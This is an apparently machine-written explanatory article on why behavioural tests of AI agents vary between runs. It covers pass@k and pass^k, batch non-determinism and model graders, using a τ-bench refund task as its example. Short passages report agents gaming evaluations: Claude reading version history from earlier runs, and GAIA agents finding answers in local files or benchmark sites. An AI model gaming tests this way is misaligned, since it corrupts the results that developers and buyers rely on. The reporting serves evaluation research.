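# Limits of Behavioural Testing for Autonomous Agents: The Cost and Non-Determinism of Repeated Runs

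## Behavioural tests, deterministic checks and what a pass is taken to show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls tools, which are programs that look something up or change something, and reacts to what they return. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate other programs. People mostly evaluate agents with behavioural tests, in which someone sets the agent a task, lets it work, and judges what it did or produced. Testers of ordinary software do much the same, but they can usually assume that a program that passes a test once will pass it again if nothing has changed. An agent can pass a task and fail it an hour later although nobody has changed anything, and each attempt takes time and money. How much a pass shows therefore depends on how many attempts were made and on what someone wants it to prove.

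### A refund agent and its test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark for agents such as those that handle returns and refunds for an online shop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks and a mock shop database with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot do both. Davis prefers whichever option saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The only right outcome is therefore that the database shows a return of the water bottle, refunded to Davis's credit card, and the agent has told Davis both figures.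 A second language model plays Davis from a written instruction that the agent never receives.

The agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model produces text, including tool calls. The scaffold (or harness) is the program around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it stops. Here it supplies the shop's policy and a list of 15 tools, passes each call to the database and returns the reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and scaffold together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the coding model Devstral 2 with two scaffolds on the same 500 software problems, and it solved 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

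A run, also called a "trial" or "episode", is one complete attempt at one task from a fresh start. In a good run of the Davis task, the agent looks up the order, works out the two amounts, asks Davis to confirm, and calls the tool that records a return. Without a fresh start, an agent may be able to use information left by earlier runs. Anthropic's engineers found that their model Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from earlier runs.

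The trajectory is the full record of a run: the model's text, its tool calls and the replies from its environment. Bjarnason and colleagues write it as a chain, C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ and so on, where C₁ is the opening context, each G is the model's output and each R is the environment's reply. The model generates each G from everything before it in the chain.

Finally, a grader decides whether the run passed. In τ-bench the grader is a script that multiplies two yes-or-no scores. One is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and the other is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The tone of the conversation and the number of look-ups don't affect the result. This makes grading fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run. An agent that records the return without asking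 Davis to confirm has broken the shop's policy, but it can still pass because the final database is the same.

Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount was at most 100. It also has a language model judge whether the agent showed empathy. The model may give a different verdict if it grades the same run again, but a script that compares two databases will not.

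### A fixed verdict on a run that may change

A deterministic check always returns the same verdict for the same input. The database comparison is one example. Another is built into the shop's tools, which return an error whenever the agent names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. Signature and schema checks are also deterministic.

A deterministic grader does not make the test result deterministic. If someone grades one stored run of the Davis task a thousand times, all thousand verdicts will agree. But if they start the conversation again, the model playing Davis might word the request a little differently, and the agent might process the exchange first. Policy would then rule out the return, and the run would fail. The database code in τ-bench is entirely deterministic, so the variation comes from the two language models, whose text differs from one run to the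 next.

*Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), an article from the software company Red Hat, explains that teams need behavioural tests because conventional unit tests replace the model with canned responses. Those unit tests are repeatable but never exercise the model's decisions, so an agent can pass them all and still launch a web search when a customer types "Hello". This seems right, but the article's comparison table also lists behavioural tests as deterministic because their assertions are, while the text says that outcomes fluctuate near the pass threshold. The table's "yes" therefore applies only to the assertions and could mislead a reader who took it to describe the agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between traditional testing, which relies on one run, and agent testing, which relies on n runs with a stated confidence. It also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive",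 for when there are too few runs to tell signal from noise.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that a recorded score can be accurate about the run but misleading about the agent. They took 84 recorded passes on long professional tasks and checked four things: whether the benchmark's grader reproduced the pass from the saved output, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's account of its success was true, and whether the result held on repetition. Only 19 of the 84 cleared all four. The other 65 were not necessarily false, since passes that nobody could re-grade offline were also excluded from the 19, but a recorded pass alone left most of these questions open.

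A test can also return the same wrong verdict on every run. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It passed 38% of them, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing always produces that outcome, so repeating the test would not expose the problem. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They distinguish this from outcome validity, which requires that a positive verdict mean the agent solved the task.

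Graders also reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because a grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%.

Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, included a broad set of task fixes in its *𝜏³-Bench* release of March 2026. Yet Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), who adapted the benchmark for Japanese in *J-tau*, found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in the version they worked from were invalid. In some of these, the customer's instruction does not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent picks the card in the reference solution only by luck. Such tasks add variation unrelated to the agent's ability.

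### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

The pass rate of a task is the probability p that a run of it passes. Evaluators estimate p as c/m, where c is the number of passes in m runs. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks, and according to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers compute it from a single run of each task (m = 1). GPT-4o passed about 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks in 2024. On the Japanese version, which is a different test, Claude Fable 5 averaged 84.5% in 2026.

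Computing c/m also requires deciding which runs count. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, retried those runs up to three times, and excluded them from the total if the errors persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under that rule, but 28.7% when the researchers counted the same kinds of error as failures. Strong models seldom make these errors, and their scores changed much less.

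Two other measures cover several runs of a task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, averaged over tasks. It suits work where someone can pick out the good attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted it from earlier work to measure a code-writing model. The model solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs pass, also averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it for customer service, where the customer gets the result of a single run and can't choose among several.

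If runs are independent and a task's pass rate is p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. With c passes in m runs, where m is at least k, the standard estimators are:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The fraction in the formula for pass^k is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run passed. The fraction in the formula for pass@k is the share in which every run failed, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one pass.

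If an agent passes a task in 7 of 10 runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. All three runs passed in 35 of these groups, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. All three failed in only one group, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%.

Chen and colleagues show that substituting c/m for p in the formula, instead of counting, gives a biased estimate of pass@k. The substitution also biases pass^k, giving estimates that are too high on average. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) uses it, raising 70/100 to the third power to get 34.3%. With a hundred runs the error is small, since the unbiased figure is 33.9%. With 7 passes in 10 runs, the substitution still gives 34.3%, but the unbiased figure is 29%.

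Red Hat, too, uses the term "pass@k" loosely. Its test runs a query eight times and requires that, say, 85% of the runs select the right tool. This is a threshold on the estimated pass rate, which differs from both measures above.

The pass^k metric is useful because it can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. For example, Agent A might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while Agent B solves each task half the time.

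| | Average pass rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They propose a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of passing a task. The score is 1 for A, which always passes the same half of the tasks, and 0 for B, which has a 50% chance of passing each one. A shop could use A for the tasks it handles and send the rest to staff, but it could not do this with B, which may fail on any task. A single benchmark run would give both agents about 50%. A second run would start to separate them, because A would pass the same tasks again and B would pass only about half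 of those it had passed before.

The example also shows that raising an average pass rate to the power k can give the wrong pass^k. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with a 75% success rate, which over three runs gives 0.75³, or about 42%. That is correct when every task has the same pass rate. For agent A, the same calculation would give a pass^8 of 0.4%, but the correct figure is 50%.

### Four claims a pass may have to support

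A single pass on the Davis task may be enough to show that the refund agent **can** do the task, since whatever happened once is possible. The pass is weaker evidence if the agent got the $54.04 by a shortcut instead of working it out, or if an agent that did nothing would also have passed. Failures count for less when the question is whether the agent can do the task, because they may come from a fault in the task itself. Anthropic's engineers regard zero passes in 100 runs by a frontier model as most often a sign of a broken task.

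The claim that the agent does the task **dependably** is about p, and supporting it requires repeated runs of the same task. It also requires a variety of tasks, because the shop needs the agent to work for all its customers, not only Davis. Even then, the evidence covers only the conditions tested. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency under identical conditions from robustness, which means performance that holds up when a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a tool times out.

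A developer who has rewritten the agent's instructions wants to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Both versions' scores are uncertain, so the difference between them is uncertain too. Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of a rise from 31% to 33% between two single benchmark passes, which could reflect a lucky run. The developer needs results for both versions on the same tasks and some idea of how much the score varies between runs of an unchanged agent.

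Passing test runs cannot prove that an agent never does a certain harmful thing, such as refunding an order to a stranger's card. A thousand passes show only that it did not happen in those runs, and only if the grader checked for it. Averages can also hide rare harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well. A deterministic check can sometimes provide a guarantee that test runs cannot. For example, if a refund tool rejects every card outside the customer's profile, the agent cannot refund a stranger's card through that tool, however the model behaves.

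### Who relies on the results

Developers run most of these tests and are best placed to interpret them, because they can read the trajectories and run the agent again. Other people often have only the result. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) distinguishes the producer, with whom such evidence originates, from the verifier, who checks it, and the relying party, who acts on it.

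A buyer is one such party, for example a shop choosing between two vendors' refund agents or a bank deciding what an agent may do with accounts. For financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a written test plan that fixes in advance the evidence needed, the minimum acceptable results, the number of runs and the ways to vary the conditions. Registries, the catalogues from which people or other agents select an agent, must deal with vendors who have a motive to exaggerate. *AgentHub* (2025), which proposes one such registry, reports this weakness in its own trials and describes a plan to plant agents that overstate their abilities, to test whether evidence requirements and behavioural checks catch them.

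Regulators have begun to ask for tests as well. Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to test agents for baseline safety and reliability before deployment, including how accurately they execute tasks. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement by the ministry MDDI, adds that IMDA is preparing guidelines for testing agentic applications.

The reports these parties receive may carry a digital signature, which shows who issued a report and that nobody has altered it since. Li and Xia stress that a valid signature does not establish that the reported event took place or that the evidence is complete. A shop that receives a signed report of a passed refund test would still have to ask how many runs the vendor made and which ones it left out of the report.

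## Why the same agent gives different results on the same task

The refund agent starts each fresh run of the Davis task with the same policy, tools and database, but the runs can end differently. The model's word choice is partly random, and the computer running it rounds its sums differently from one moment to the next. The customer, the tools and the grader may also behave differently each time. Testers can remove some of this variation, but they can only average over the rest.

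### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program running the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token.

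T is the temperature, which the developer can set. Suppose the refund agent is about to tell Davis what it will do, and only two tokens are plausible: "return", with a score of 2, and "exchange", with a score of 1. At T = 1, "return" has a probability of 73%. This rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. Raising the temperature shrinks the leading token's advantage, but the token with the highest score always remains the most likely. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score.

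In this example, about one run in four at T = 1 would start with the exchange and therefore fail. Most draws matter far less, like the one that decides whether a reply opens with "Sure" or "Certainly". But a run can contain thousands of draws, and an early difference changes the input to everything that follows.

On an ordinary server, a model can give different outputs for the same input even if the developer sets the temperature to 0 or fixes the seed, the starting value that determines which random numbers the computer produces.

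### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic in practice

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1000. In pairs, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

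Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a Python example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

A model's scores come from a great many such sums, and a server does not always add the numbers in each sum in the same order. Servers process several users' requests together, as a batch, to keep all parts of a graphics processor (GPU) busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case with two processing units and a row of four numbers for each request. If the batch contains only one request, the program splits its row so that each unit can add one pair, and then combines the two results. If there are four requests, each unit adds whole rows from left to right. With the four numbers above, the same request would get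 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same request can give different answers because the server processes it in a batch with other users' requests, which keep changing. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give exactly the same answers. The lab says the common explanation, that the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives identical results, and the operations that models use to produce text do not add numbers in the order the units finish.

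Results also depend on other aspects of how the server handles requests. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server may process a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or reuse computations it stored for an earlier request. Such reuse is likely to be common with agents, because their scaffolds typically resend the whole conversation at each step. *Vosti* compared scores with and without reuse for the model Llama 3.1 8B, on the default settings of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons.

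These differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they change the text only where two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

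Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly. They gave four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters ten questions from MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. They ran each question 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, on four types of GPU, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They recorded how much each token's probability varied over the 50 runs, up to the point where the texts first diverged, so that they always compared identical contexts.

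About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. But roughly 90% of the probabilities were also below 0.1, so most of them belonged to tokens that the model was unlikely to pick. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved much more. The underlying scores had shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but a shift has little effect on the probabilities when one token scores far higher than the others. For example, if the gap between two tokens' scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, whereas 99% becomes 99.1%. The pattern was similar for all models and GPUs, and the variation grew with batch size. Each model ran on a single GPU, which Fu and colleagues regard as the best case for repeatability.

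They conclude that rounding will also affect the text at temperatures above 0. This is true, but it probably matters little for an agent's pass rate. If "return" has a probability of 50% in one batch and 52.5% in another, the choice of token still depends almost entirely on the random draw. The larger problem is that a fixed seed no longer reproduces a run. Fu and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from a single run, by looking for tokens where an alternative was almost as probable. This would take little compute, but they did not try it on agents, and it would miss any variation that arises outside the model.

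### Tools, simulated users and hosted models

Real environments can change between runs, unlike the deterministic mock shop in τ-bench. A web search may return different pages from the day before, a product may have sold out, or a network fault may make a tool time out. Any of these changes the text the model receives, so its next step may differ even if the model is deterministic.

Timing can also change the result. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) used language-model agents to test a car's infotainment system by tapping its screen. After each tap, the scaffold waits three seconds and takes a screenshot. A message that appears and vanishes during the wait never reaches the model, and such short-lived screens contributed to false alarms. Once, the whole screen went black for reasons unrelated to the function under test. The agents correctly reported a defect, but they might have found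 none on another run.

The researchers also ran six scenarios five times each under identical conditions. Three gave the same result every time, including one with a known defect. In the least stable scenario, the agents had to switch a Wi-Fi access point on or off. The function worked, but the agents reported it as working once and as defective twice, and the other two runs ended in errors. Azevedo and colleagues write that only the errors varied and that any verdicts the agents reached were the same across runs, but the Wi-Fi results contradict this. The experiment also cannot show whether the device or the model caused the difference, because both could vary.

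The simulated user in a test conversation is another source of variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Apple in which agents act on photos and screenshots that a user sends them. GPT-5.4 plays the user, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges whether it played the part properly. The simulated user fails if, for instance, it leaves out a detail that the task depends on or makes up a fact. Depending on the agent, the judge failed the user in 30 to 72 of the 258 tasks. Excluding those tasks left the ranking of the agents almost unchanged, but it broke a tie at 41.5% between GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Kimi 2.6, which then scored 45.8% and 41.3% respectively.

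The judge probably overestimates how often the simulated user fails. A human expert checked 100 of the conversations and found 10 such failures. The judge flagged 21, only 4 of which the expert also counted as failures.

Many agents use a model that another company hosts and can change. Fu and colleagues mention research on detecting providers that substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Even if the model stays the same, running it on a different GPU or software version can alter its arithmetic. Someone who repeats a test a month later may therefore be testing a slightly different agent, which makes old results less informative.

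Testers can avoid much of this variation by using a mock shop, or by recording the tools' responses and replaying them. This makes runs easier to compare, but it also removes some of the difficulties the agent will face in real use.

### When the grader is a model

When a model grades the runs, its grading can also vary. Ma and colleagues tried to separate this variation from the variation between runs. They first repeated the whole benchmark three times, with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent run for every task. The agent's score had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. They then had the grading model grade a fixed set of recorded runs three times. The standard deviations were still 0.95 and 0.79, even though only the grading could change.

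On these figures, the judge may be responsible for much of the variation. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent sources add up, and for GPT-5.4 the judge's variance is 0.90 out of a total of 1.46, or about 60%. For Kimi 2.6, however, the judge alone varied more than the judge and the agent together, which could only happen by chance. Three repeats are too few to tell how much of the variation comes from the judge. By a formula that Fu and colleagues use, the standard error of a standard deviation σ from N runs is about σ/√(2(N − 1)), which is half of σ for three runs.

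Ma and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise are small and do not change the ranking of the models they retested. This seems fair for an average over 258 tasks. The average is less informative about any one task, because changes from pass to fail may offset changes from fail to pass, leaving it almost unchanged.

Repeated grading also cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. Ma and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on 100 trajectories with the majority verdicts of three human experts. The judge failed 12 of the 44 runs that the experts had passed, and passed 2 of the 56 that they had failed. Switching to a different judge changed scores much more than repeating the grading did. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with the usual judge, 53.5% when Gemini 3.0 Flash graded the same trajectories, and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5-397B. Two evaluators who use different judges could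 therefore report scores almost ten points apart for the same runs.

### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Inference, or running a trained model, is batch-invariant when a request's result does not depend on the rest of its batch. In He's method, the program adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even when another order would be faster. In the earlier example, it would always add in pairs, or always from left to right.

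Three operations in a typical model need this treatment: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Attention is the hardest, because the server often has to divide a long text among several processing units. The usual program might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts under a different load. He's version always divides them into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same place. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

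Two open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on certain chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, whereas an earlier release required Nvidia's H- or B-series. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which also makes runs at temperatures above 0 repeatable if the seed is fixed.

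The slowdown from deterministic inference varies widely. In He's test, a set of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the same work took 34% longer on average with SGLang's two faster configurations. Both tests used the small model Qwen3-8B. On much larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74%, which would make the same work take almost four times as long. A request that needs determinism can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on a different way to get repeatable output, reports that when one such request joined ten ordinary ones on a server, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

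Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size of 256 with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. Because the batch size never changes, most of the faster standard routines always add numbers in the same order. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits large evaluations with hundreds of simultaneous runs. With only a few runs, most of the computation is spent on dummy entries, and the method can be slower than the one it replaces.

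Whether the existing modes give repeatable results depends on the model. Qin and colleagues compared scores bit by bit in recent versions of both engines. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, the modes of both engines failed some comparisons in every category, and vLLM's scores never matched exactly when the server divided the prompt differently. However, vLLM does not list Gemma 3 among its tested models, and a difference in the last digit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. A tester who needs exact repeatability should still check it for the model in question. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof of determinism that rests on stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but so far it supports only one GPU.

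### A repeatable run is still one draw

SGLang's documentation says that deterministic inference "improves reliability and user experience" in production. This is correct if reliability means that the same request always gets the same answer. But deterministic inference does not necessarily help an agent complete more of its tasks, or make one test run enough.

Suppose the refund agent passes the Davis task with 70% of all possible seeds. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the developer chooses another. If everything else stays the same, a hundred repeats with that seed will either all pass or all fail, because they are copies of a single draw. The tester would wrongly estimate the pass rate at 100% or 0%. Temperature 0 has the same drawback. There is no seed to vary, but the one path the model takes may still depend on several near-ties that could easily have gone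 the other way.

Customers will not repeat the test prompt word for word. Qin and colleagues define determinism only for requests with the same prompt, random state, model and configuration. Zhao and colleagues likewise exclude changes of hardware, software version and number format. If Davis writes "swap" instead of "exchange", or a slow tool returns an error instead of an order, the model gets a different input. The guarantee of determinism then no longer applies, and the outcome may change. Tests on identical requests cannot measure how often this happens to agents.

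Repeatable runs are useful for other purposes. A developer who sees the agent refund the wrong card in one run out of fifty can replay that run to look for the cause, instead of waiting for the error to happen again. An auditor could rerun a vendor's test and check that the trajectory matches the vendor's report. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, which seems about right. Replaying a run also requires the model that plays Davis to be deterministic and the tools to return the same replies. A shop that rents its model from another company depends on that company to switch the mode on.

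*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference as a goal and defends variability in models' output. Testers, at least, can have both, although the paper presents them as alternatives. A tester can run the Davis task with a hundred different seeds and record the seeds. The runs will differ, so the share that passes is an estimate of the pass rate under those conditions, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce each run.

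## How much results vary between identical runs

Random draws and rounding can make two runs of the refund agent take different steps, but both may still end in the correct refund. To find out how often the result changes, several research groups have repeated whole tests under identical conditions. In most of their results, an agent's overall score changes by a few percentage points between benchmark passes, while results on individual tasks change far more often.

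### Ten runs of 500 software tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the issue is resolved. The models were Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral 2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developers recommend. The researchers ran every task ten times in each of these twelve configurations, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

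Across the ten benchmark passes, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A researcher who ran the benchmark only once could have reported either figure.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and the variation was larger in four. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. The increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value. Temperature 0 also lowered some scores. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0.

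The results on individual tasks varied more than these scores suggest:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column is pass@5 minus pass^5, the share of tasks on which five runs would include both passes and failures. DeepSWE-preview would have mixed results on more than a third of the tasks, although its score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

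The paper gives 24.9 points as its largest gap but describes it in two ways. The introduction calls it the gap between best-case and worst-case performance, which cannot be right because DeepSWE-preview's gap is 37.4 points. The results section calls it the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5, which occurred when Devstral 2 went from 35.4% to 60.3% in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The same model averaged 63.8% in nano-agent at temperature 0. Devstral 2 may have been able to solve many of these tasks but did so only occasionally in R2E-Gym, the less suitable scaffold.

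### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at the recommended temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The first difference typically came less than 1% of the way through the trajectory.

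Such early differences are expected above temperature 0, and many do not affect the outcome. Two runs can word their first sentence differently and still make the same repair. Where runs first differ is therefore a poor guide to how often their outcomes differ.

One pair of runs did end in opposite outcomes. The agent had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides a long list into pages. The method would let a program loop over the pages. Qwen3-32B attempted this in nano-agent at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. At token 94, the model wrote that it would "search" for the Paginator class in one run and "check" the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched only the file where it assumed the class would be, while in the second it searched the whole directory.

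The model's assumption about the file was correct, but in the first run it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second run, it examined more of the code, found the right place and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to token 94. This is plausible, but the misplaced insertion came later, after many other points where the runs could have diverged. A proper test would restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the pass rates.

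Some differences between runs seem to matter more than others. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments (the details they give a tool). Consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, but variation in the arguments had no significant relationship with it. The Django case does not fit this pattern, because both runs first called the same command-line tool and only the argument differed. An agent that works mostly through a command line makes most of its decisions in the arguments, so the finding may not hold for coding agents. The paper leaves that question to future work.

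### Customer service and general assistance

The original τ-bench results from 2024 showed large differences between runs. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed 61.2% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task in all eight runs, was below 25%. If every task had had a pass rate of 61.2%, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. The agent's temperature was 0 and the simulated customer's was 1, so the customer may have caused much of the variation. In a single run of each task, used to study failures, GPT-4o passed 65.2%, four points above its average.

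In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 questions of GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 others because of known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it.

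The study's outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)², with p estimated from the five runs. An early version of the paper mistakenly gave a task a score of 0 whenever its five results were not unanimous, so older figures from the study understate the agents' consistency. The corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87.

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An average of 0.87 therefore means that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results, and an average of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% did.

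Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score covers robustness and predictability as well as consistency across repeated runs, but they also describe outcome consistency on its own as low for all models. Excluding the 24 flawed airline tasks raised accuracy substantially but did not reliably make the agents more consistent, so faulty tasks do not seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency.

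Princeton's researchers also discovered that agents running GAIA could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory or on websites that host the benchmark. An agent that finds the answers in only some runs will look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

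### Longer tasks

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, all n steps succeed with probability sⁿ. At s = 99%, an agent completes 92% of 8-step tasks but only 72% of 32-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) warns that a pass at a benchmark's usual length is therefore almost no guide to performance twenty steps later. In its tests, the rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model.

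In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B of 2024 to the much larger Kimi K2.5 of 2026. They sorted 396 tasks into four groups by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which gave 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler scaffold, the average pass rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and was 52.1% on the longest.

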